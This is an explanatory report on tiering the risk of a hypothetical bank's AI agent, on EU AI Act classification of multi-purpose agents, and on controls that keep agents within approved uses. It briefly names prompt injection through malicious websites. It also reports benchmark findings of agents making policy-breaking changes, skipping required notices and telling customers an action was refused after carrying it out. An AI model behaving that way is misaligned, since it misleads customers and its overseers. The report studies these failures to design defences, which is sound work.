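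A risk register lists numbered risks for each capability. Each entry describes a failure (the agent errs, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions) and the harm that follows. Khoo and colleagues advise organisations to keep only risks that research or real cases support. Each risk has its own controls, at three levels: cardinal controls, which every system must have; standard controls, which teams should adopt or adapt; and best-practice controls, recommended for high-risk systems.

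The invented bank's replies to customers go out in its name without review, so the register treats them as official communication, which carries RISK-031 (inaccurate promises or statements). Refunds count as business transactions, which carry RISK-032 (transactions outside authorised limits) and RISK-033 (leaked payment credentials). These entries are more useful to an engineer than a score of 3 for action authority. The register also covers the risk of an agent promising a customer something the bank won't honour, which none of TrustX's twelve dimensions directly addresses.

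An organisation then has to decide which risks matter in its own setting. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum score for each. Khoo and colleagues work through a hypothetical agent called Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports. One of its 38 applicable risks is prompt injection through malicious websites, which scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The company's minimums are 3 and 4, so this risk needs controls, such as filtering web content before it reaches the model. Ten risks meet the minimums, and they have 17 associated controls.

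A second hypothetical agent, Vibe Coder, builds and deploys simple web apps. It has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 need controls. Part of the increase over the first agent comes from Vibe Coder's wider capabilities, and part comes from its company's lower likelihood minimum of 3. So the counts alone can't show how much riskier Vibe Coder is.

Khoo and colleagues say their framework has not yet been evaluated empirically. Their worked example also contains an error. It gives Researcher ten risks, but the published register lists three of them (RISK-023, RISK-036 and RISK-038) under tool choice, computer use and programmatic interfaces, which are not among Researcher's capabilities. Perhaps the numbering changed between drafts. A bank that cited risks only by number in its approvals could apply the wrong controls because of a similar mismatch.

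### Tiers without arithmetic

An organisation can also assign tiers without scores. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by the likely consequences of failure. Failure in a critical use, such as healthcare, can cause irreversible harm. Failure in a high-tier use, such as managing financial accounts, can cause significant but recoverable harm. Scheduling and research assistance are moderate. Tasks are low-tier if their results are easily verified, such as information retrieval or drafts that a person reviews.

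A reader can apply this scheme in a minute but has to judge the hard cases without its help. The bank's account questions could count as "financial account management", which is rated high, or "information retrieval", which is rated low. Syed and colleagues also rate the severity of particular agent failures, which they label as their own illustrative judgments rather than validated scores.

The OCC's consequence-based framework includes an illustrative tiering method and tier definitions. For uses with greater consequences, it suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger resilience measures. The OCC says the framework does not imply a requirement to aggregate AI risk. Since the framework isn't binding, a bank can use another method or write its own.

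### Scoring the bank's three uses

TrustX is the easiest of these methods to apply in full, because its rubric is short and its rules are explicit. Suppose the bank's agent sends summaries, answers customers and pays refunds without prior approval, while employees can step in. Suppose also that it remembers only the current session and fetches last week's meeting notes from the document store. The scores below are one reasonable reading of the rubric:

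| Dimension | What earns a 1, a 2 and a 3 | A: meeting summaries | B: account questions | C: refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Person involved in every action; person can intervene; no real-time oversight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task; a whole function; the enterprise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions; chained workflows; continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
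| Action authority | Reads or advises; creates or changes content; executes transactions | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system; several; outside or cross-domain systems | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user; a team or department; the enterprise or the public | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory; memory within a session; long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full; partial; irreversible or cascading | 2 | 2 | 2 |
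| Control authority | Works alone; supervises agents; runs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public; internal or confidential; regulated or most valuable | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | None; limited; across sessions or by inference | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs; several controlled outputs; external paths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| **Average** | | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
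| **Highest score** | | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Tier** | | 2 | 3 | 3 |

L3 is a fair autonomy level for all three uses, since Liu and colleagues give it to transaction agents, and using it changes none of the tiers. The bank had guessed that the tiers would be low, medium and high, but TrustX gives medium, high and high.

Summarising a staff meeting and paying out refunds get the same average score. The summaries score 2 on eight factors, because they draw on several internal systems and go to a whole team. Refunds score 2 on only four factors, but they score 3 on the two that make them dangerous. Using the highest score instead of the average separates these two uses, but it puts account questions level with refunds, since both involve regulated data.

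The $200 cap is the bank's most effective limit, but it doesn't lower the agent's score. An agent that could refund $200,000 would also score 3 for action authority. Other controls do lower the score. An agent with constrained outputs scores 1 for data egress, and one whose every action involves a person scores 1 for autonomy, on the debatable assumption that the person is paying attention. TrustX therefore mixes inherent risk (the risk before any controls) with residual risk (the risk that remains after them). A bank could add one control, drop a tier, and no longer be required to have some of the other controls. GovTech avoids this by having an organisation assess the risks, choose controls, and only then decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

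Small changes in the facts can also cause large changes in a use's tier. If the agent kept its own memory of past meetings instead of fetching the notes, persistence would rise to 3 and meeting summaries would join refunds in tier 3, even if the agent used the same notes. Summarizing a board meeting about a takeover would also be in tier 3 because the data is more sensitive, which seems right.

### One number for the whole agent

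If the bank wants a single score for the agent, it can average all 36 scores, which gives 58 divided by 36, or 1.61. TrustX has no average that leads to tier 3, but if the medium band starts at 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2, the high band would naturally start at 2.5. The agent would therefore be medium, and refunds would get a kill switch and closer monitoring but no third-party validation.

The refunds barely change the average. With only meeting summaries and account questions, the agent would score 1.58, so giving it a payment tool adds just 0.03. If the bank adds a fourth use that scores 1 on every dimension, the average falls to 70 divided by 48, or 1.46, and the whole agent drops into the low tier even though it still pays refunds.

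Taking the maximum protects against this, because a single score of 3 puts the agent in tier 3. But then meeting summaries, which would be in tier 2 on their own, also need third-party validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps the board's approval. The maximum also doesn't show the added risk when the bank adds refunds, because account questions had already put the agent in the top tier.

Better weights would not fix either calculation, because the bank needs to know which use is risky and a single number doesn't show that. The maximum is still a sensible way to decide how carefully to review the agent's overall ceiling.

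### Why the arithmetic goes wrong

The scores in these rubrics are ordinal, meaning that they rank answers without measuring the distance between them. Executing transactions is riskier than editing content, which is riskier than reading, but averaging the scores treats these two steps as equal, which nobody has shown. Suppose the bank keeps every answer but relabels the levels 1, 2 and 10, on the view that the top level is far worse than the middle. The averages become 1.67 for summaries, 2.08 for account questions and 2.83 for refunds. If it relabels them 1, 2.5 and 3 instead, summaries average 2.00 and refunds 1.83, so summaries now look riskier than refunds. All three sets of labels keep the levels in the same order. The maximum avoids this problem because it depends only on that order, which is probably the best argument for TrustX's rule.

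Averages also count related facts more than once. Liu and colleagues give their tool-using agent a 3 for system reach and a 3 for data egress, both because it can call outside services. The ability to cause irreversible harm would add only one 3. An organisation can reduce this double counting by merging dimensions whose scores nearly always move together, but it has to score a fair number of agents to find out which ones do.

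The maximum, however, is very sensitive to scoring mistakes. If a use deserves no 3s, but an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving one on each of twelve dimensions, the use has a 46% chance of landing in tier 3 by accident, assuming the mistakes are independent. The same mistakes would hardly change an average. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a primary limitation and say that different users may get different results, but they don't measure how much the results differ.

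A second assessor could dispute several entries in the bank's table. For example, the table gives refunds a blast radius of 1 because each refund affects one customer, but the rubric gives a 3 to anything "public-facing". A score of 3 wouldn't change the tier for refunds, but it would put a harmless chatbot that explained branch opening hours in tier 3.

GovTech's pair of five-point scales has a different fault, which it shares with every risk matrix (a grid that crosses likelihood with impact). Suppose the bank defines a likelihood of 3 as a 1–10% chance each year and 4 as 10–50%, and defines an impact of 3 as a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 and 5 as anything over $1 million. It then compares these two risks:

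| | Chance each year | Loss | Expected loss each year | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment credentials leak | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent pays a batch of wrong refunds | 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 | 4 | 3 |

Researcher's company used minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. With those minimums, the wrong refunds need controls, but the leaked credentials don't unless a cardinal control covers them. The bank would be working on the wrong refunds, even though their expected loss is about one-sixtieth that of the leaked credentials. Matrices are most likely to fail like this when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern.

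Two risks in the same cell can also have very different expected losses. For a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, the expected loss could be anywhere from $1,000 to $50,000 a year. One simple fix for the worst cases is to treat any risk with an impact of 5 as relevant, however unlikely. This applies TrustX's critical-dimension idea to GovTech's scale.

Khoo and colleagues criticise Engin and Hand's approach, which tracks agents along continuous dimensions, because organisations would struggle to quantify the dimensions and calibrate the thresholds. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own scales. They rate the likelihood of Vibe Coder deleting data at 4 because another coding tool once did so, yet they also call such failures "relatively rare". A more cautious reader of the same evidence could have chosen 5 and a more relaxed one 2, and a score of 2 would have removed the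 risk from the list.

Cut-offs give teams a reason to argue for the lower number. A team could move refunds into tier 2 by changing only two entries, saying that the agent "creates refund instructions", which the payment system then carries out, and that fee histories are confidential rather than regulated. The highest score would fall to 2, although the agent would do exactly what it did before. The team may believe these claims, since people who have worked on a project for months tend to think well of it. Khoo and colleagues have developers declare their system's capabilities, risks and controls on a standard form, which a central team then validates and audits. This should help if the central team checks the agent's actual permissions as well as the form.

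### What a score is still good for

Even a crude score makes reviewers answer the same questions about every use, including some the use's owner might not think to ask. The exact weights, such as whether long-term memory counts as a 3 or a 10, hardly matter for this purpose.

Scores can also help a bank decide which uses to review first. A bank with 40 uses can't examine them all in the same week, so it can start with those that score 3 for action authority or reversibility. It should keep all twelve scores and a written reason for each, not just the total, so that anyone who later disputes a tier can challenge a particular score.

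It seems best to treat the calculated tier as a proposal that an independent reviewer could raise or lower, with a written reason. The bank could count how often reviewers change the tier. If they lower half of the tier 3 results, the rubric is probably too strict or the reviewers are too lenient, and the written reasons should help the bank work out which.

The bank can also run the tests that neither framework reports. Two teams could score the same ten uses separately and compare their tiers, which would take a few days. Checking the tiers against what goes wrong takes longer. High-tier uses have stronger controls, so they may have few incidents even if the tiers are right. The bank would therefore have to count the mistakes its controls caught as well as the ones that reached a customer.

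## How does EU law classify one agent with many purposes?

EU law determines whether a bank's agent is high-risk, regardless of the bank's own rubric and cut-offs. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets many duties for high-risk systems. Most fall on the *provider*, who develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under their own name. A *deployer*, who uses a system under their own authority, has fewer. Most of the rules that matter for a multi-use agent are in *Article 3*, *Article 6* and *Article 25*, which the European Commission publishes online.

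The classification depends on a system's *intended purpose*. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. An agent is high-risk if ranking job applicants is one of the uses its provider intends, but not merely because it could rank them.

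### Two routes into the high-risk class

One way a system can be high-risk is by being a regulated product or a safety component of one. This applies only if certain EU safety laws cover the product and require an outside body to assess it. Office agents will rarely qualify this way.

The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses listed within each area count. The Commission can change the list only through a formal legal act.

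The Commission explains how it interprets these rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the authorities that enforce the Act will probably use them as a starting point.

In the part of the draft on Annex III, the Commission explains that classification depends only on whether a system's intended purpose *includes* a listed use. An agent with many purposes is therefore high-risk as a whole if even one of them is a listed use, however many harmless uses it also has.

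None of the invented bank's three uses is on the Annex III list, assuming the bank operates in the EU. The bank put refunds in its top tier because a mistake loses money, whereas Annex III covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The agent would normally become high-risk if the bank also had it assess individuals' loan applications, because the list includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness. Monitoring and evaluating workers' performance is listed too, which gives the bank a legal reason to keep its ban on using meeting summaries to appraise staff.

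### The exceptions

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that has a listed use if the system is meant to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
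- do preparatory work for an assessment.

All four exist because such a system doesn't materially influence a decision. A system that profiles people can't qualify for any of them. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like someone's reliability or performance at work.

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, because they remove protections for fundamental rights. Its recruitment examples are the most useful ones for an office agent:

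| What the system does | Class in the draft | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes interview times and sends reminders | Exempt | It handles only logistics |
| Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It confirms one fact |
| Audits past hiring decisions using anonymised data | Exempt | People have already made the decisions |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt | It has no meaningful influence on the application process |
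| Writes a job description and works out the qualifications itself | High-risk | The qualifications affect who can get the job |
| Searches online profiles and shortlists candidates | High-risk | It filters people |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | Its output is a main input to the decision |
| Suggests changes to a candidate's CV, for the candidate only | Not a listed use | The employer has no control over it |

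A general office agent could do most of these tasks in a week. The two job-description examples may differ only in what the recruiter types. If she pastes in a list of qualifications, the task is exempt, but if she writes "draft an advert for a payroll manager", the agent chooses the qualifications and the task is high-risk. The exceptions were easier to write for software with one fixed function.

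### An agent sold for almost anything

Under the general part of the Commission's draft, an agent offered for general use can still have a high-risk purpose. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the system's intended purpose as including those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

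A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't keep an agent out of the high-risk category if the rest of the provider's presentation contradicts it. Suppose a company advertises "one assistant for every office job" and shows it sorting CVs in a demonstration video, but its terms forbid using it for recruitment. The agent is still high-risk. The Commission wants any limit on use to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials. A general ban on "high-risk uses" would probably not be concrete enough, since few customers know which uses Annex III lists.

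All of this concerns how the provider describes the agent. The draft doesn't require the software to block requests to rank applicants. An agent can therefore fall outside the high-risk class and still do high-risk work for any customer who ignores the instructions.

### Human reviewers and linked agents

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class because, according to the Commission, a reviewer doesn't alter the system's purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider who could use oversight to leave that class would escape the oversight requirement. What people do can still be evidence for an exception, for example by showing that the system only tidies up a report that somebody has finished.

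The Commission gives the example of a system that checks job applicants' backgrounds and labels them low, medium or high risk. A person is supposed to review each file, but when there are many applicants, the employer may drop those labelled "high risk" before anyone opens their files. The Commission classes this system as high-risk, and it cannot qualify for an exception because it profiles people. Under TrustX, by contrast, a system gets the lowest autonomy score if a person is involved in every action.

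Splitting the work between several agents doesn't change the class either. For example, one agent might extract skills from CVs, a second might compare them with the job description, and a third might rank the applicants. The Commission would treat all three as one system because their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, even though the first could look like a preparatory tool on its own. It names agentic systems as a case where this applies. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

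### An office agent ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells an office agent that reads documents, writes emails and fills in spreadsheets. All the company's materials rule out using it for recruitment. A retailer buys the agent, receives 300 applications for one post and has the agent rank them. A manager then interviews the top ten applicants.

The retailer's legal position depends first on whether the exclusion was effective. If the software company's sales team had demonstrated the agent on CVs, recruitment would be part of the intended purpose, so the software company would have the provider's duties and the retailer would only be a deployer. Excluding recruitment alone might not keep the agent out of the high-risk class, because an agent sold for general office work could also grade trainees or assess credit. This example therefore assumes that the company consistently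 excludes every use listed in Annex III.

In that case the agent was not high-risk when the retailer bought it. But ranking applicants is a listed use, and none of the exceptions covers it, even with the manager's interviews. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer that modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk counts as the provider of a high-risk system. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The retailer now has to meet the provider's obligations, including risk management, data governance and a conformity assessment, which is the process of demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements.

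The software company stops being the provider of that specific system. It would normally have to help the retailer by handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But Article 25(2) removes this duty if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exclusion that kept the software company out of the high-risk class therefore probably also frees it from this duty. The retailer would have to demonstrate compliance for a model it did not build, with no right to the documents it needs. It would do better to stop using the system for recruitment and buy a product whose vendor accepts the provider's duties for that use.

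It is unclear what counts as modifying an intended purpose. The retailer didn't change any code, and it can't rewrite the software company's sales materials. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour, but it doesn't specify when such misuse counts as modifying that purpose.

The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) draws a practical distinction between deployers and providers, using Microsoft's Copilot as an example. If a recruiter has Copilot translate or summarise CVs and then assesses each candidate herself, her company remains a deployer. If the recruiting team builds an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, the company may become a provider. This is sensible, but the summaries are harder to classify than they look. The Commission's draft treats "competence profiles"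 that affect shortlisting as high-risk, and a summary that drops half of someone's experience could have much the same effect. Whether summarising counts as high-risk probably depends on whether the recruiter still reads the CVs.

*How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, a CEE Legal Matters article by Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex that predates the draft guidelines, discusses whether a company could become a provider if one employee, without permission, breaks the provider's policy by using Copilot to screen CVs. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, calls the provisions a "massive time bomb" because a company might not know it had become a provider. A rejected applicant could find out first by requesting the personal data the company holds about them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever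 is higher. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

### What a company's own list of approved uses changes

A deployer's list of approved uses generally doesn't affect the risk class of an agent it bought, because classification depends on the intended purpose stated in the provider's materials. If a vendor sells an agent for every office job, including recruitment, a company that approved it only for meeting summaries is still, on a literal reading of the Act, the deployer of a high-risk system. This seems disproportionate. Bertuzzi's article raises a similar problem, in which a provider lets a few valued clients screen CVs but forbids all others from doing so. It suggests that these could count as two systems with different purposes, though this is uncertain without official guidance.

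The list matters more when it permits a use the provider excluded. If the retailer's list includes ranking job applicants, the retailer can't plausibly blame a rogue employee, and the list is good evidence that the retailer itself changed the agent's purpose. Approval by a careful internal committee wouldn't help the retailer. Neither would an internal "medium" risk rating for the task, because a company's own risk tiers have no standing under the Act.

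A ban on ranking applicants would help the retailer argue that an employee acted without its authority, but it is less decisive because Article 25 contains no exemption for companies that prohibited the use. Also blocking the agent's access to the retailer's applications folder would strengthen the argument and make the misuse less likely.

An organisation that develops its own agent and puts it to use under its own name is itself the provider. Its approved uses help to define the intended purpose once they are in the technical documentation and the instructions to staff. If the invented bank built its agent, the prohibited uses in its approvals would therefore have some legal weight, but much less if the bank told employees on its intranet that the agent could help with anything.

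### Disputed points in the draft

The rule on broadly presented agents is probably the most important part of the draft for general-purpose products, but critics can draw on the Act to challenge it. Before the draft appeared, Bertuzzi's article in CEE Legal Matters reported the view of Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, that a provider could argue that it had not designed its system for a high-risk use and had merely failed to prevent one. On this view, deployers would carry most of the responsibility. The Act's definitions give this argument some support because they place foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, whereas the Commission treats foreseeability as a reason to count a use as part of that purpose.

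The Commission holds that a provider must describe the intended use unambiguously, and that a provider who promotes an agent for high-risk work can't exclude that work in the small print. This is convincing when the advertising promises help with any job, but less so when the provider describes a flexible tool without mentioning hiring.

Fewer agents may fall into the high-risk class by default than critics fear. Providers can stay out of it by writing the same exclusions into everything they publish, and some had restricted uses in their licence terms even before the draft. The duties then pass to any deployer that uses the agent for an excluded purpose, though deployers usually know far less about the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern.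 Customers therefore need to read the provider's exclusions before they approve a use.

Critics also object that providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. The Commission says the exceptions keep classification proportionate, and points to safeguards. A provider must record its reasons before the system goes on the market and show them to the authorities on request. The authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

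Providers must also enter exempted systems in a public EU database. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, would have dropped this requirement. The EU's data protection bodies advised against the change because it would undermine accountability, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Parliament and the Council restored the requirement with simplified content, according to the e-alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomes the restoration but objects that providers now have to publish less, which makes these systems harder to track.

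The database has a larger gap for office agents. It covers systems that have a listed use but qualify for an exception. A provider that concludes its agent has no listed use doesn't have to register it as exempt, and a consistent set of exclusions would support that conclusion. The public would then have no entry to check, even if hundreds of customers were using the agent to rank applicants.

The boundary of a linked system is the least settled of these points. The Commission has good reason to assess linked agents together, since a provider could otherwise avoid the rules by splitting one system into harmless-looking pieces. But the Annex III document describes the rule in two ways. One passage covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A later passage denies the exceptions to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems",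 without mentioning a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this would exclude an interview scheduler merely because it worked alongside other agents. The Commission probably doesn't mean this, as the passage refers back to a paragraph on a different subject and may just need editing. The final version should also clarify who the provider is when a deployer connects agents from two vendors, neither of which intended the combination.

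### When the rules start

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was the lack of technical standards, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains in its October 2026 update. Providers that follow the official standards are presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

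The guidelines are late as well. The Act required the Commission to provide them by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out more than three months after that, and the consultation on it closed on 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, while *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, finds no formal timetable. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. A company that wants to use an agent in recruitment therefore has about a year to prepare, with only a draft to work from.

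## Which controls keep an agent within its approved uses?

The EU's rules determine who is responsible when an office agent ranks job applicants, but an organisation needs its own controls to stop the agent from doing it. Some controls are much firmer than others. A *structural control* is a limit that software outside the model enforces, such as blocking a tool. A *model-based control* is a check by another AI model, such as a classifier that flags answers outside the approved use. A *prompt-layer control* is a limit stated in the model's instructions, which the model may fail to follow.

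IMDA prefers structural controls, particularly for riskier actions. It advises organisations to block a tool or make it read-only rather than tell the agent not to use it. An agent may "forget" a written limit, and users tend to word such limits inconsistently. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules. Harmful content, for example, takes too many forms to list, so a model-based check may work best.

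The table runs from the firmest control to the weakest, with examples from the invented bank:

| Control | Where it acts | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing tools and data | Between the agent and other systems | No document search in customer conversations | Anything the agent writes without a tool |
| Fixing the order of steps | In the workflow software | Fee lookup before any refund | Mistakes within a step |
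| Strict formats | Where a request enters a tool, or an answer leaves the agent | A refund request must name a recorded fee | Values that are valid but wrong |
| Model-based checks | On messages and proposed actions | A classifier that flags investment advice | Mistakes that the checking model also makes |
| Written instructions | In the text the model reads | "Do not give investment advice" | Any case where the model misreads or ignores them |

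### Removing tools and data

Under *least privilege*, an agent gets only the access its task needs. If the bank doesn't give the agent the payment tool in conversations about account questions, nothing a customer writes there can make it issue a refund.

Withholding data can also prevent ordinary mistakes. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires from a client's policies and past answers. Early versions relied on expired documents. The team organised the documents by version, expiry date and topic instead of telling the agent to check the dates, so only current and relevant documents reached the agent.

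Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, limits what the agent that runs its monthly payroll may do and which data it may use. Before each pay cycle, the human resources director issues a credential, a cryptographic authorisation that software can verify. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the government-mandated contribution rates, the rules for expense claims and the most the agent may transfer in total, which is the sum of base salaries plus a buffer.

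Every action then goes through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of computer hardware that checks actions against the credential and blocks and logs any that the credential doesn't allow. Salaries and bank account numbers never leave the protected area. The agent receives only reference codes and general reasons why an item needs attention, so an attacker who took control of it couldn't make it disclose a salary.

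The credential can still allow incorrect payments. If base salaries total $1 million and the buffer is 5%, the ceiling is $1,050,000, and a $30,000 overpayment could fit under it. A false expense claim in an eligible category could also fit. If the director enters the wrong contribution rate, the hardware will enforce it. Terminal 3's account has no figures for blocked actions or payroll errors, so it is evidence that the design is feasible but not that it reduces mistakes.

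None of this limits what an agent says. Khoo and colleagues list conversation as a separate capability, and the bank's agent would keep it even with no tools. A customer who asked whether to move savings into shares could still get investment advice, because the model can write it from what it learned in training.

Some tasks also require the agent to have access to sensitive data. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three unnamed models 12 ordinary tasks with no attacker involved. The team came from the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes, which each ran the tasks in their own test environment. In one task, a customer with an internal risk flag asked for a refund. The agent had to use the flag to follow the right procedure, without revealing the flag to the customer.

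In the Korean institute's runs of the refund task and a delivery enquiry, two of the models met 83% to 98% of the criteria for correct work, but at most 20% of their runs met every criterion for handling data safely. Across all the tasks, 15% to 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. For refunds, the bank could use Terminal 3's approach, with software that reads the flag and tells the agent only which procedure to follow.

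### Fixing the order of steps

In a fixed workflow, software controls which step comes next and the model only does the work within each step. The Singapore bank OCBC uses one at its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, where staff write memos explaining where a client's wealth came from. The system reads tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then drafts a memo that follows the bank's guidelines.

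Each OCBC agent has one narrow task, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking. It starts only when the workflow triggers it, and it cannot decide whether to accept a client. People review the work at critical points, including after the system assesses the financial documents, and they approve the final memo.

The workflow stops a drafting system from gradually becoming a decision-making one, but it doesn't make the memo accurate. If an agent reads a dividend of $40,000 as $400,000, the wrong figure will pass through every step until a reviewer notices it. OCBC's account gives no error rates.

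*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) used a simulated bank to measure how much a fixed workflow helps. Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each handled 156 cases under five software arrangements, for a total of 3,120 conversations. In one arrangement, the software ran all the relevant lookups and then asked the model for a structured decision. In another, the model chose each step itself. Huyut scored the agents' recorded actions and messages, and counted violations separately from wrongly refused requests.

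The fixed workflow handled 90.5% of cases correctly, compared with 88.8% when the model chose the steps. Neither arrangement broke a rule about the order of steps, such as checking identity before disclosing account information, in 144 relevant conversations, so these models hardly needed software to keep the steps in order. A fixed workflow is still worth having for refunds, because zero violations in 144 conversations is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which at 2,000 refunds a day would be 40 violations.

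*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether agents follow required processes. Seven models worked through 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. In one banking task, US rules require the bank to tell a customer that it needs written confirmation of an error and where to send it. An agent could skip this notice and still file the same dispute as an agent that gave it.

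The models reached the right result in 69.3% of runs, but also followed the required process in only 13.8% of runs. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. The rates are uncertain because another AI model judged many of the process requirements. It agreed with a human expert on 88% of the 120 runs they both assessed, and its mistakes were more often too lenient than too strict.

In the standard version of the test, the agent prepares a draft, and software submits it only after the customer confirms the details. When GPT-5.4 could submit drafts directly, the share of its runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Nearly all of that fall came from rules about submission. With those rules left out of the scoring, the share was 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The software reliably enforced confirmation but had no clear effect on whether the agent gave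 the required notices.

### Strict formats and rules in code

A tool with a strict format accepts only certain fields and values. The bank's refund tool could accept the identifier of a recorded fee instead of an amount and an account number. The payment software would then look up the amount and the customer's account, so the agent could not overpay or pay somebody else. The agent could still refund a fee that the bank had charged correctly.

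A format can also cause new failures. In Huyut's fixed workflow, the model wrote its list of actions and then its message to the customer in a single structured reply. In several conversations, the model listed an action, then corrected a date calculation halfway through the message. The software carried out the action, but the customer read that the bank had refused.

False denials like this accompanied 41% of the violations in the fixed workflow and 26% of those across all five arrangements. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the 14-day withdrawal period and then told the customer it couldn't. Huyut cautions that the scripted customers may have prompted some of these denials, because their second message assumed a refusal. A manager who checked only transcripts would still have counted these cases as correct refusals, so reviewers should also check the action log.

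Most of the other problems involved dates. Under every arrangement, the models handled only 67% to 71% of loan withdrawals correctly, mainly because they miscounted days. Huyut used moderate-sized models with reasoning switched off, and stronger models may count better. But ordinary code can count days, and Huyut recommends it for any rule that amounts to arithmetic.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into a gate, which is software that allows or blocks each tool call. This can spare an organisation with a long policy from writing all the code by hand. A language model extracts candidate rules from the policy, and a program then checks whether each rule can work. The gate itself uses no language model and bases its decisions on tool results and the user's messages, not on the agent's claims about what it has done.

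Many of the candidate rules were unusable. One implemented "authenticate the user before any action" by blocking every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could have started. Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 5 of 53 for a retailer passed the checks.

Yu, Kim and Choi tested the surviving rules on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), tau2-bench tasks require the agent either to make a correct change or to refuse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used the benchmark partly because it separates tools that read data from tools that change it, which makes any change easy to detect.

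The gate made a large difference:

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail: changes that broke policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline figure without the gate depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes. A looser reading gives 36.8%, which is still high. With the gate, the agent made far fewer changes but became significantly more likely to complete the same airline task on two, three or four attempts in a row.

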